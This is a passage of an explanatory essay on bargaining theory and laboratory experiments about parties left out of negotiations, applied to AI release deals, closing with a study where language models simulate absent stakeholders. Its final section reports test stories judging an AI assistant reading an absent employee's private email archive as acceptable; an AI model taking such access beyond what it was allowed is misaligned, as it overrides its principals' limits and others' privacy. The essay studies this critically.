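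Ellingsen and Paltseva object that an empty core shows only that the theory makes no prediction, not that it predicts failure. Aivazian and Callen's wording is consistent with this. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, quotes their conclusion that the theorem "cannot be proved if the core of the game is empty".

Coase thought that a world without bargaining costs was worth studying only as a step towards the real one. Adding these costs can make an agreement stable, but only if they don't rise much with the number of signatories. If every deal cost 2 however many firms signed it, any two firms would gain 2 and all three would gain 3, so no pair could do better by leaving an equal split. If each signatory added 1 to the cost, all three would gain only 2, less than the 3 needed to keep every pair from leaving. In 2003, Aivazian and Callen showed that an empty core is more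 likely when costs rise faster than the number of signatories. Costs that rise this way seem more realistic for talks among governments.

A developer and one government can agree on early access without consulting anyone else, so a wider safety agreement has to offer them at least as much as that deal would. A unanimity rule that everyone obeyed would solve this problem, because no subgroup could secure anything without the rest. Every division of the gains would then be in the core, meaning that no subgroup could do better by making its own deal.

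### Holding out

Unanimity has a different weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release is worth 60 to a developer and would cost ten hospitals 5 each. Every hospital has a veto, and the developer approaches them one at a time, promising to pay when the model comes out. Once nine have accepted 5 each, the developer has 15 left, so the tenth can demand almost 15 for its signature. Every hospital would therefore prefer to sign last, and delaying for this reason is called *holding out*.

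The problem gets worse when the hospitals know more about their losses than the developer does. Suppose each hospital is equally likely to lose 2 or 8, and only the hospital knows which. The developer makes each of them one final offer. A hospital will always accept 8, but paying that to all ten would cost 80, which is more than the release is worth. The developer's most profitable plan is to offer 8 to five hospitals and 2 to the other five. The release then goes ahead only if all five hospitals offered 2 have low losses, which happens about 3% of the time, even though the release is worth more than the total harm 83% of the time.

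With a single hospital and a release worth 6, the same developer would offer 2 and get a deal whenever one was worthwhile. With the ten hospitals, a better scheme than final offers might save some of the lost agreements. But a hospital with a low loss would still have a reason to claim a high one, and the claim would be hard to ignore because the hospital could veto the deal.

### Staying away from the talks

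Parties can also refuse to negotiate. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a truly voluntary negotiation has two stages. People first decide separately whether to take part, and then only the participants bargain.

An example in Okada (2018), *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, shows how a party can gain by staying out of an agreement. Suppose the parties are four developers that can pay into a fund for repairing vulnerable software. Each has 10 to spend, and every unit in the fund gives each of the four a benefit of 0.4. If all four pay in everything, each ends up with 16. If three pay in everything and the fourth pays nothing, the fourth ends up with 22, its own 10 plus 12 from the fund, while the other three get 12 each.

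The three developers that pay end up with less than the one that doesn't, but none of them can gain by leaving. If one left, the other two would get back only 8 each for the 10 they put in, so the fund would collapse and everyone would have 10. Each developer therefore wants the fund to exist and hopes to be the one that doesn't pay.

In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small bargaining costs can eliminate the efficient outcome. They conclude that some coercion may be necessary. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, an experimental test of their argument, confirmed that the outcome falls short of full efficiency, but by less than they had predicted.

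Okada replies that the talks needn't end when three developers have signed. The four then have a combined 58, but would have 64 if the last one joined. If they split the extra 6 equally, the latecomer gets 23.5 and the others 13.5 each, so the latecomer ends up 10 ahead of each developer that signed first. Okada proves that, under certain conditions, repeated renegotiation eventually brings everyone in. His model also has an equilibrium in which all the players join at once and share the gains by Nash's rule, provided the talks are unlikely to break off between rounds. A software release leaves less time for renegotiation, because attackers may get the model before the last developer has joined.

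A *minimum participation requirement* gives developers a better reason to join early. If the fund starts only when all four have signed, a developer that stays away gets 10 instead of 16. The requirement works by giving every developer a veto, which also brings back the danger that one will hold out. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) shows that players who care only about their own payoffs will vote for an efficient requirement, but players who dislike inequality may block an efficient coalition that would let others free-ride.

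Being able to exclude people who don't pay doesn't always help. Ellingsen and Paltseva describe two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the good cable, each family gains 8. But suppose family A refuses to contribute, expecting to buy access from family B later for half of what it is worth to A. Family B would then gain 4 from buying the good cable and 5 from buying the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one. Family A gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by splitting the cost of the good cable.

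A developer could similarly let others build a shared testing laboratory, then negotiate access later. The laboratory would be worse than one they could all have built together. The argument assumes that family A can refuse to hear offers. It also assumes that refusing prevents A from making its own offer, which Ellingsen and Paltseva admit is more debatable.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

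Parties may delay or stay away to get a better deal for themselves. They may also wait because they hope someone else will prevent a harm they all fear. *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) studies a seller with one item and several possible buyers, where the buyers who miss out suffer a loss that depends on who gets the item.

Suppose a developer will sell exclusive early access to a model to one of three governments. Two are allies that each value the access itself at 11, and the third is their rival, which values it at 10. An ally loses 1 if the other ally gets access and 10 if the rival does. The rival loses nothing if an ally gets it. The developer meets one randomly chosen government at a time and names a price. The negotiations have a deadline, and everyone knows all these figures.

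The allies will pay more as the deadline approaches, because they grow more afraid that the rival will get access. Working back from the last meeting shows that an ally would pay about 14.7 when two meetings remain and 13.8 when three remain. With four or more left, it would pay only about 13.2, because there is still a good chance that the other ally will buy first and keep the rival from getting access. The developer can expect about 13.6 by waiting, so it doesn't sell until three meetings remain. If it meets the rival at all three, the rival gets access, which is the outcome the allies most wanted to avoid.

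Jehiel and Moldovanu show that without these side effects there would be no such delay, and the buyer who valued the item most would almost certainly get it. Their companion paper, *Cyclical Delay in Bargaining with Externalities* (1995), finds that long delays can occur even without a deadline.

The governments in this example suffer when they miss out on the deal, but they are all in the talks. Harm to people outside the talks wouldn't delay an agreement, because the parties don't bear it. If a sale to an ally endangered hospitals in Lisbon, for example, it would go ahead just as quickly. An agreement may therefore be fast only because the people it harms had no part in making it.

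### A vote and nothing to show for it

Majority rule prevents one party from holding out, but it allows a majority to ignore everyone else. The standard model of this is in a 1989 paper by the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn. A randomly chosen member of a group proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and the members vote. If the proposal fails, the draw is repeated.

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2009), in *Gaining Power through Enlargement*, analyse a version with three voters and 120 points, in which any two voters can pass a proposal. If a proposal fails, all three return to the same position, so each can expect 40. The proposer therefore offers 40 to one of the others, keeps 80, and leaves the third with nothing. The proposer and the partner form a *minimal winning coalition*, one that would lose the vote if any member left. By the same reasoning, the proposer on a nine-member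 board would keep five-ninths of the sum and give one-ninth each to four others and nothing to the remaining four.

Proposers look for the partners who will settle for the least. *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2019) explains why a strong position can get someone left out of a coalition. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob if her proposal fails, then Carol if his fails too. If all three proposals fail, Alice gets 60 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 10.

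If the talks reached Carol, she would offer Bob just over 30 cents, keep the rest, and give Alice nothing. Bob can foresee this, so on his turn he could buy Alice's vote for a cent and leave Carol with nothing. Alice can foresee that, so she buys Carol's vote for a cent and keeps almost the whole dollar. She would get almost all of it whatever the fallbacks were, because she proposes first.

A developer usually writes the first draft of a release plan. If the developer needed only a majority to approve it, it could look for whichever party would accept the weakest safeguards, and a hospital group that insisted on strong ones would be the first to lose its place in the coalition. People may be less ruthless or far-sighted than the model assumes. Subjects in Agranov and colleagues' experiments moved towards equal shares as the game became more complicated, but a party with a vote can still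 get nothing under majority rule.

### The paradox of new members

Adding a voter can also change the balance of power among existing voters, even if their votes stay the same. In 1976, Steven Brams and Paul Affuso called this the *paradox of new members*.

Suppose a board votes on releases. The government has three votes, the developer two and the hospitals two, and a proposal needs five to pass. A consumer group then joins with one vote, and the threshold stays at five. The table lists every coalition that can pass a proposal and the members whose departure would leave it short of five votes.

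| Winning coalition | Votes | Members it can't lose |
|---|---|---|
| Government, developer | 5 | Both |
| Government, hospitals | 5 | Both |
| Government, developer, hospitals | 7 | Government |
| Government, developer, consumers | 6 | Government, developer |
| Government, hospitals, consumers | 6 | Government, hospitals |
| Developer, hospitals, consumers | 5 | All three |
| All four | 8 | None |

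A voter's *Banzhaf share* measures how often that voter is decisive. It is the number of winning coalitions that would stop winning if that voter left, divided by the sum of these numbers for all voters. Before the consumer group joins, only the coalitions in the first three rows exist. The government is decisive in all three, and the developer and the hospitals in one each, so their shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. After the consumer group joins, the government is decisive in five coalitions, the developer and the hospitals in three each, and the consumers in one, so the shares become 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. The developer's and the hospitals' Banzhaf shares have each risen from 20% to 25%, although each now has a smaller share of the votes.

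They gain because the government has lost its veto. Before, no proposal could pass without the government, but now the other three can outvote it. The effect is much larger if the voters are bargaining over money. Drouvelis and colleagues calculate that, with 120 points to divide and up to 20 rounds of proposals, the strongest voter can expect 118 points before the new member joins, and the two middle voters 1 each. Afterwards the strongest can expect about 45, the middle voters about 30 each, and the newcomer 14.5.

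The strongest voter can also gain from a new member. Suppose the original board needed only four votes, so that any two members could pass a proposal. Each member would have a Banzhaf share of 1/3 and could expect 40 points. If the consumer group joins and the board keeps simple majority rule, a proposal needs five of the eight votes. The government's share rises to 5/12 and its expected points to almost 45, even though it would never choose the consumer group as a partner. The developer now needs either the government, which would accept 45 points, or both the hospitals and the consumer group, which would want 46 between them, so it chooses the government every time instead of half the time.

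When Greece joined in 1981, the European Community tried to avoid such shifts by leaving existing members' votes in the Council of Ministers unchanged and requiring the same percentage of votes to pass a proposal. Brams and Affuso later showed that Luxembourg's power index rose anyway. Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom received larger shares of the budget after Greece joined, but Drouvelis and colleagues warn that other things may have changed at the same time.

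Banzhaf shares treat every combination of voters as equally likely. A developer and a group of hospitals will often disagree about a release, and if they never vote together against the government, the government keeps its veto in practice. The board's designers therefore have to consider which members might form a majority, as well as how many votes each has.

### Choosing the parties and the rule together

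When the parties are dividing a fixed sum, no voting rule can make any division stable unless someone has a veto. Without a veto, every member is left out of some winning coalition. That coalition could take the whole sum, so a stable division would have to give it everything already and leave the excluded member with nothing. This applies to every member, and they can't all get nothing, so no division is stable. On the original five-vote board, the core (the set of stable divisions) contains only the division that gives everything to the government. After the consumer group joins, the core is empty.

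Vetoes therefore require more care as the number of parties grows. Adding parties also makes majority rule riskier for a group whose votes the others don't need, unless the rule guarantees every party a minimum that no majority can take away. In the three-voter game, suppose each voter is guaranteed 20 points. The proposer can then bargain over only the remaining 60, and the result changes from 80, 40 and 0 to 60, 40 and 20, with the average still 40. For a release, the parties might vote on everything except a guaranteed month in which hospitals can test and repair their systems before the model reaches everyone else.

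Liability, which protected the public in the earlier example, can also work when losses are hidden. Suppose the developer may release the model without the ten hospitals' consent but must pay each of them 5, the average loss. It would always release the model, because it would pay 50 for a release worth 60. This would be a mistake in the 17% of cases where the total harm exceeds 60, and a hospital that lost 8 would be left 3 short. The average net benefit would still be 10, compared with 10.7 if the model were released only when worthwhile and about 0.8 with ten vetoes and final offers.

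Liability does better on these figures because money can make up for the harm and the developer can pay. Neither is true of a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns, and it may also be impossible to prove in court which model an attacker used. Vetoes often prevent an agreement, but this matters less when the harm would be irreversible and waiting is safe, so they may be worth having in those cases. It would make sense to limit vetoes to such decisions and give them to few parties.

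The economist Holcombe argues that people who can easily bargain with one another design public policy, while the difficulty of bargaining excludes everyone else. The patients of a hundred hospitals would have to find one another, agree on what they want and pay someone to negotiate before a seat at the negotiations was of any use to them. A guaranteed minimum or a right to compensation would cover them even if they never organised, as long as a regulator or a court was willing to enforce it.

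## Laboratory negotiations with absent, powerless or represented parties

Most of the calculations so far assume that people care only about their own gain and can see several moves ahead. Real bargainers also care about fairness and make mistakes. To see how much this matters, economists and psychologists pay volunteers, usually students, to bargain over small sums of money. They can then change one rule, such as who has a vote, and compare the deals.

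### A third person with no say

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In 1998, the economists Werner Güth and Eric van Damme added a third player who could receive money but couldn't propose or reject anything. In the early rounds, the two active players mostly agreed to split the money equally among all three. *Sharing with the Powerless Third* (Schwaninger, 2021) explains that in later rounds, proposers learned to exploit the advantage of moving first, and responders cared mostly about their own share.

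Schwaninger replaced the single offer with open negotiation. He recruited 144 students in Vienna and made 96 of them bargainers. In each round, two bargainers had two minutes to divide 72 points, worth about €10, between themselves and a student who had no part in the talks. They could exchange as many offers as they liked, but only as numbers on a screen. If they didn't agree, all three got nothing. There were 20 rounds, and bargainers met a new partner in each of the last 15.

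Those 15 rounds produced 703 agreements. The excluded student received something in 65% of them, but on average got about 15% of the points, less than half of an equal share. The most common results were nothing and exactly one third. When the excluded student received something, the two bargainers kept equal amounts in 94% of cases.

The same bargainer often gave the excluded student a third of the points in one round and nothing in another, depending on the partner. Schwaninger attributes this to people comparing themselves with each of the others separately and disliking being behind at least as much as being ahead. Suppose the proposed split is 36 points for each bargainer and 0 for the excluded student. A bargainer who gives up 6 points alone narrows her lead over the excluded student but falls 6 behind her partner. If both bargainers give up 3, she still narrows that lead and stays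 level with her partner.

Schwaninger combined this idea with Nash's rule. Suppose a fairly selfish bargainer loses 0.225 points of value for each point she is ahead of the excluded student. Splitting the 72 points two ways is then worth 36 − (0.225 × 36) = 27.9 to her. Splitting them three ways is worth 24 to each person, because nobody is ahead.

Her partner in one round feels each point of the lead as a loss of 0.35, so the two-way split is worth 23.4 to him. Her partner in the next round feels a loss of 0.45 per point, so the same split is worth 19.8. Both partners would prefer the three-way split, which is worth 24 to each negotiator. With the first partner, however, the product of the two negotiators' values is higher for the two-way split (27.9 × 23.4 = 653, against 24 × 24 = 576), so the excluded student gets nothing. With the second partner, the two-way product falls to 552, so the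 excluded student gets a third.

This model accounts for 79% of the variation in what the excluded students received. Schwaninger used the same deals to estimate how much each person minded being ahead and to test the model, which makes a good fit easier to get. But the estimates also agreed somewhat with what people gave away when they decided alone (a correlation of 0.40).

The offers show the same pattern as the final deals. In 720 opening offers, no bargainer proposed to pay more than their partner towards the excluded student's share. Later in the talks, bargainers made 890 counteroffers that raised this share, but they offered to give up more than their partner in only 31 of them.

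Negotiating may make people less willing to give on their own. Schwaninger cites an experiment by Panchanathan and colleagues (2013) in which two people could each give money to a third. When they decided separately, 36% gave more to make up for a partner who gave little. When they could talk and had to keep their promises, 75% of their agreements left the two givers with equal amounts.

If developers and officials behave similarly, a developer that would accept a costly safeguard for hospitals may refuse to be the only one paying for it. A government that wants the safeguard could offer to share the cost. It could also make the opening offer, since the Viennese bargainers' final deals tended to give the excluded student more when the first offer did. An important difference is that the excluded students could only gain from a deal, while a release can leave a hospital worse off. People may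 feel more strongly about causing harm than about failing to share.

### Adding a voter

Adding a voter can make some existing voters more powerful, as the board in the previous section showed. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, tested this with 160 students in Nottingham, using the same numbers of votes as that board.

Each group divided 120 points, worth £3.60 on the three-member boards and £4.80 on the four-member board. Every member wrote a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the group tried again, up to 20 times. Students played ten games, changing groups and roles, and earned £12 on average. The table gives the average points for each member, with the prediction for selfish, far-sighted players in brackets.

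| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Member with three votes | Each member with two votes | New member with one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of seven, so the largest member has a veto | 69.5 (118) | 25.2 (1) | – |
| Four of seven | 41.4 (40) | 38.9 (40) | – |
| Five of eight, with the new member | 52.8 (45) | 29.8 (30) | 7.6 (14.5) |

The paradox appeared in both comparisons. When the largest member began with a veto, the new member's arrival raised the middle members' average from 25.2 to 29.8 points. In the last four games, after the students had gained experience, the increase was larger, from 20.6 to 30.6. When any two members could pass a proposal at the start, the largest member gained instead, rising from 41.4 to 52.8.

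The middle members could join the new member to outvote the largest one. Only 12% of games ended with the three doing so and leaving the largest member nothing, but the possibility improved the middle members' terms. In the last four games, when the largest member and one middle member split the points between them, the largest took about 66, compared with 77 when it had a veto. On an AI board, hospitals could similarly benefit from a consumer group's vote without ever voting with the group against the government.

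The largest member instead gained over the four-of-seven board by being in more winning coalitions, while its share within them hardly changed. It was in 85% of the winning coalitions with no members to spare after the new member joined, compared with 63% on the smaller board.

The new member held one eighth of the votes but received only about 6% of the points, roughly half of what the theory predicted. A consumer group that joined such a board might therefore help the hospitals or the government more than it helped itself.

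Experience also made the students less generous. In the first game, 35% of groups split the points equally among all their members. By the tenth, only 4% did, while 90% formed a coalition just large enough to win and gave everyone else nothing. Even so, members with an advantage rarely exploited it fully. A member with a veto could in theory have taken almost all the points, but averaged 79 in the last four games.

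Each party's influence depends on the negotiating procedure as well as the number of votes. In an earlier experiment by Montero, Sefton and Zhang, anyone could make or amend a proposal at any time. The paradox appeared there too, but the largest member earned more than under the stricter procedure, both with a veto and after losing it.

### Majority rule or a veto for everyone

A party's fallback can help or hurt it, depending on the voting rule. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, tested this with 240 students in Bilbao. Groups of three divided 100 tokens, worth €30, by either majority vote or unanimity. After each failed proposal, the talks had a one-in-three chance of ending, in which case each player received a preset fallback. The three fallbacks always totaled 60 tokens, so a deal gave the group 40 more.

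Theory predicts that under unanimity each player will get their fallback plus an equal share of the extra 40. Under majority rule, a high fallback can be a handicap, because proposers look for partners who will accept less.

| Players' fallbacks | Average tokens under unanimity | Average tokens under majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20 and 40 | 12.5, 27.0 and 44.2 | 32.5, 32.4 and 30.4 |
| 0, 0 and 60 | 12.3, 12.3 and 58.7 | 33.1, 33.1 and 28.5 |

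The player with the highest fallback did best under unanimity, as predicted. Under majority rule, proposers usually tried to form a coalition of two. When they did and the possible partners had different fallbacks, they chose the one with the lower fallback 85% of the time. But exclusion clearly reduced the average earnings of the player with the highest fallback only when that fallback was 60. With fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

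A player with a fallback of 60 tokens, the amount they would have received if the talks had collapsed at once, averaged only 28.5 under majority rule. The other two could pass a deal that left this player worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, the same player still averaged slightly less than 60, because the others resisted unequal terms. They offered 51 tokens on average, though it made no sense for the player to accept less than 60.

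Resistance to unequal terms also slowed agreement under unanimity. With equal fallbacks, 77% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 46% under unanimity. With fallbacks of 0, 20 and 40, 78% passed under majority rule and 30% under unanimity. In the unanimity games with equal fallbacks, even small departures from an equal split made a proposal less likely to pass. A split of 34, 33 and 33 passed 85% of the time, 36, 32 and 32 passed 57% of the time, and 40, 30 and 30 passed 38% of the time. Players with a fallback of 0 who were alone in rejecting a proposal lost substantially by it on average.

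In the Bilbao experiment, players with a fallback of 0 earned about 33 tokens under majority rule and 12 under unanimity, which gave every player a veto. That veto could stop a proposal from passing, but it left everyone's fallback the same. The public's veto in the earlier example helped because it stopped the developer and the government from releasing the model when the talks failed. The Bilbao results therefore don't necessarily count against giving a weak party that kind of veto.

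The majority results apply only if the losing side has to accept the vote. The player who had a fallback of 60 and ended up with 28.5 had to accept the outcome, but a developer that could withdraw its model after losing a vote would not.

### Deals that leave nobody out

Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, studied when three people will make a deal together even though any two of them could make one without the third. Over 12 sessions at Waseda University in Tokyo, students could make offers in any order. A deal needed the consent only of the people in it, and many of the deals excluded someone.

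In one game, three players could earn 120 points together. A and B could earn 90 on their own, A and C 70, and B and C 50. An equal split of 40 each is unstable because A and B could leave and take 45 each. A split of 65 for A, 30 for B and 25 for C is stable because no pair could earn more on its own, so it belongs to the core. In other games the core was empty, as it was for the two factories and the laundry.

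Groups were much more likely to include all three players when the core wasn't empty, and their deals were often in the core. This supports the earlier suggestion that a broad agreement should offer each smaller group at least as much as it could get on its own.

Some groups still made deals that failed even a weaker test, under which a pair leaves only if both members would gain by splitting equally what they could earn together. This happened mainly because the groups overlooked the weakest pair. For instance, if A takes 76 points and leaves B and C with 22 each, B and C would do better to make their own deal and take 25 each. In AI talks, small governments or hospital groups might overlook similar alternatives unless they discuss them among themselves before negotiating with a developer.

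### Bargaining at the expense of later people

People who aren't born yet can't make a deal or vote against one. Van Treek and colleagues studied how negotiators treat them in five experiments, some of them simulated negotiations, with 524 participants (*Present generation's negotiators realize their interests at the cost of future generations*, 2023). The negotiators faced two conflicts at once, one with the person across the table and one between their own interests and those of a later generation. They tended to put their own immediate interests first, according to idw's *New study shows present generation's negotiators ignore consequences for future generations* (2023).

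This result fits Majer and colleagues' hypothesis that negotiators settle their present dispute first. It could also come from selfishness, or from the difficulty of keeping two conflicts in mind. Selfish negotiators need a rule or someone who can stop them, whereas overloaded negotiators might only need the later generation's interests put on the agenda as a separate item.

In the Vienna experiment, a bargainer who cared about the excluded student could help that student only if the partner also agreed to pay. If two governments were negotiating over AI, one that wanted to protect future generations might similarly hold back unless the other made the same sacrifice.

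### A proxy for the next group

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy: asking one negotiator to speak for people who come later, as an *imaginary future generation*. The philosophical case for such proxies leaves open whether one would change anybody's mind, which an experiment can examine.

The researchers arranged students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan into 12 chains, each with five groups of three that made decisions one after another. The first group chose between option A, which paid 3,600 yen (about $35 at the time), and option B, which paid 2,700 yen. They also decided how to share the money among themselves. If they chose A, both options became worth 900 yen less for every later group. If they chose B, the next group faced the same options.

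Choosing A therefore always earned a group 900 yen more than choosing B. If all five groups chose A, they would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in total. If all five chose B, they would receive 2,700 each, or 13,500 in total. Nobody could reward or punish an earlier group for its choice, because its members had already taken their money and left.

In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card that made them the proxy. The researchers told the proxy to negotiate for the groups that would follow, but paid the proxy in the same way as the other two members, out of whatever the group chose. The other five chains had no proxy. Each group had ten minutes to decide and received nothing if it ran out of time.

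With a proxy, 21 of 35 groups (60%) chose the sustainable option B. Without one, 7 of 25 (28%) did.

Kamijo and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but their main test treats the 60 groups' decisions as independent. In fact, each group saw on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, and those choices determined how much money was left. A group that saw four others choose B might have copied them, so one early decision could have influenced several later ones.

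One way to avoid this problem is to compare only the first group in each chain, which had no earlier group to copy. Five of the seven first groups with a proxy chose B, compared with one of the five without. With only 12 groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 24% of the time.

Another way to analyze the experiment is to treat each chain as a single result. Chains with a proxy averaged 3 sustainable choices out of 5, and chains without one averaged 1.4. If proxies made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 5% of the time. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence for proxies, but weaker than the comparison of 21 sustainable choices in 35 with 7 in 25 suggests.

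In the recorded discussions, 23 of the 33 proxies whose final opinion was clear favoured option B. About 54% of the other members of their groups also ended up in favour of B, compared with 28% of the students in groups without a proxy. These members also spoke in favour of B more often. Discussions with a proxy lasted nearly six minutes on average, compared with three and a half without one.

Ten of the 33 proxies ended up supporting option A, against the interests of the people they were meant to represent. They gained from A like everyone else in the group, and nobody could replace them for choosing it. Paying proxies according to what later groups received might have changed their choices, but the experiment didn't test this.

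The proxy seems to have mattered most in groups that weren't already generous. A questionnaire after the discussion sorted the students into those who cared about other people's results and those who cared mainly about their own. Among groups with at least one member who cared mainly about their own results, none of the 9 without a proxy chose B, but 13 of the 21 with a proxy did. The proxy made little difference where all three members cared about others, as 7 of 16 groups chose B without a proxy and 8 of 14 did with one. The number of groups in each comparison is small, and the groups came from the same linked chains.

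The experiment can't separate the effect of being heard from the effect of having a share in the decision. The proxy was one of three people who had to agree on a choice, and anyone who refused to give in could threaten to let time run out. A commissioner who sends recommendations to a government has much less power. The proxy in Kochi also replaced an ordinary member of the group, so we can learn little from the experiment about adding a proxy to a large negotiation. Kamijo and colleagues expect the effect to depend on how many members are proxies.

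Kamijo and colleagues also warn that the setting may have exaggerated the effect. The participants were Japanese students and the instructors were professors, so some proxies may have done what they thought the professors wanted. They recommend repeating the experiment in societies with weaker social norms and less respect for rank, and suggest Australia. The whole experiment also took only about 90 minutes, and students could see members of later groups in the waiting room, whereas real negotiators cannot meet people who have not yet been born.

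The team has since taken the method to Japanese towns, where some residents play the future generation, others play the present one, and the two sides work out a plan for their district together. The exercise in Yahaba, described earlier, belongs to the same movement. These trials are more realistic than the laboratory experiments because residents deal with real local questions and real neighbours. But in the laboratory, researchers could measure exactly how much each later group gained or lost, while it will take decades to learn whether the people of Yahaba chose well.

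### From student groups to AI negotiations

A Nottingham student could win at most £4.80 in one game, and choosing the sustainable option in Kochi cost each group member about 300 yen. A developer that delays a model may give up a large part of a year's revenue. Being fair costs little when the stakes are this low, so the experiments may overstate how much real negotiators would give to outsiders. Larger stakes could also have the opposite effect, since a negotiator may take more care over a hospital's patients than over a small payment to a stranger.

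Anonymity could bias the results too. The students in Vienna and Nottingham didn't know whom they were bargaining with and would never have to explain themselves. Officials and executives can expect journalists, courts and voters to ask about a deal, at least if its terms become public. The secrecy around the testing framework for AI models narrows this difference between the real talks and the laboratory.

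Professional negotiators also have far more practice than any of these students, whose choices changed as they played. In Nottingham, equal splits nearly disappeared within ten games. In Vienna, transfers to the excluded student fell during the first few rounds and then held steady at about 15%. Professionals also answer to shareholders or ministers who may not want them to be generous. It would be unwise to count on their sense of fairness to protect a group that has no vote.

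The sizes of these effects are therefore weak evidence about AI. The rough doubling of sustainable choices in Kochi does not imply that a proxy would double the number of cautious AI releases. The experiments are better evidence about how decision rules work. Adding a voter can strengthen another party, and a party that would do well without a deal can lose by majority vote what a veto would have protected. Both effects follow from the number of votes and what each side can get without a deal, so they could also arise among governments and companies. Bargainers' reluctance to give more than their partner is a fact about people, so it is less certain to apply to organisations.

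In all these experiments, the researchers decided who could propose, vote or speak. Developers and officials can partly decide this themselves, and they have a stake in the decision. An experiment closer to their situation would let the two bargainers in Vienna choose whether to give the excluded student a vote, and would make the student lose money if the bargainers agreed on a bad deal.

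## AI models that simulate the absent parties

The proxies in the Kochi experiment were students with a card telling them whom to speak for. An AI model could do the same job for every absent group at once, at little cost. Some researchers go further and propose that a model work out what all the affected people would agree to, so that nobody has to gather them.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes this proposal for AI systems in general. Its approach is *contractualist*, meaning that it judges a decision by whether the people affected would agree to it under fair conditions. Ideally, those people would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Because they rarely can, the paper argues that an AI system should estimate what they would agree to, and put more effort into the estimate when a case is unusual and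 the stakes are high. The idea comes from *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues), which bases a theory of human moral thinking on what rational bargainers would agree to.

### How the simulation works

The most demanding method that Levine and colleagues tested is *virtual bargaining*. They instructed a model to list everyone involved, then list the possible actions, including ones the case description doesn't mention. The model then had to simulate a negotiation among these people, as if they were all present and knew everything relevant, and recommend whatever they would agree on. It had to treat the result as the moral answer and ignore any other moral ideas it had learned.

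Levine and colleagues use Nash's rule to define the ideal agreement, so the best one has the highest product of the parties' gains. They then subtract the cost of finding it. If *m* is a method, such as applying a rule or simulating a negotiation, the system should choose the *m* with the highest expected value of

(product of the parties' gains under *m*) − (cost of *m*).

A simulation is worth running if what it reveals about people's interests raises the expected product by more than the simulation costs.

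The subtraction makes the result depend on the units used to measure gains, a problem that Nash's own rule avoids. Measuring one party's gains in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by 100, which doesn't change which agreement is best. But the amount subtracted for the simulation becomes 100 times smaller relative to the products, so the formula may now favour the slower method although nothing real has changed, and someone would have to choose the units. The experiment avoided this by telling the models, as a rule of thumb, to simulate a negotiation only if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate.

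### Nearly perfect scores

Levine and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their instructions on 130 short stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to an absent neighbour's property. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had used similar stories to study moral judgment in people. The main test had 240 stories about AI assistants at work.

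Half of these were easy, because breaking a rule would do a lot of harm for a small benefit to one person. The other half were hard, because breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone involved, so the obvious rule gave what the researchers considered the wrong answer.

On the easy stories, all the models were nearly perfect whatever their instructions. On the hard ones, models that had to apply simple rules did badly, and models that had to answer yes or no without reasoning did better but still made noticeably more mistakes than on the easy stories. Models told to use virtual bargaining were nearly perfect on the hard stories too, though they gave the longest answers. Models that could choose between rules and bargaining scored in between, and having the choice helped o4-mini, the smallest of the four, the most.

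These scores measure agreement with Levine and colleagues, who decided the correct answers themselves. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard story and to keep it in every easy one. They based these answers on mutual benefit, which they also told the models to look for in the virtual bargaining instructions. The results therefore show that the models could follow the instructions when a story spelled out the gains and losses, but not that real people would have agreed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested, also helped write the 240 stories.

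One of the stories about Hank shows that a simulated agreement can leave out compensation for the person affected. A stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a single flower in his neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one, and the correct answer is that he may do it. A real neighbour who could refuse would ask for some of the money, and Nash's rule would give each of them about $500,000. But in the story, Hank can use the money however he likes, so the neighbour may receive none of it.

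### The model's list of stakeholders

The instruction to list everyone involved leaves the model to decide who counts as involved. In one story, an AI assistant can save a project by reading a work email in the private archive of Chloe, an employee who is away and can't be reached. The project would bring her team a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. DeepSeek R1 listed Chloe, her director, the team, the company and its clients, and concluded that they would all agree to let the assistant read the email.

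The list left out other employees, although they also rely on nobody searching their archives. They were easy to leave out because the model had been instructed to assume that its decision wouldn't necessarily set a precedent. Including them might not have changed the answer, but the model never simulated what they would say.

Levine and colleagues scored only the final yes or no, so their results don't show how complete the lists were. In another story, an assistant could open a file of patients' genetic data to check a date for a footnote. The correct answer is no, but a model could give that answer without taking the patients into account, because the story describes at length how the researcher responsible for the file would suffer.

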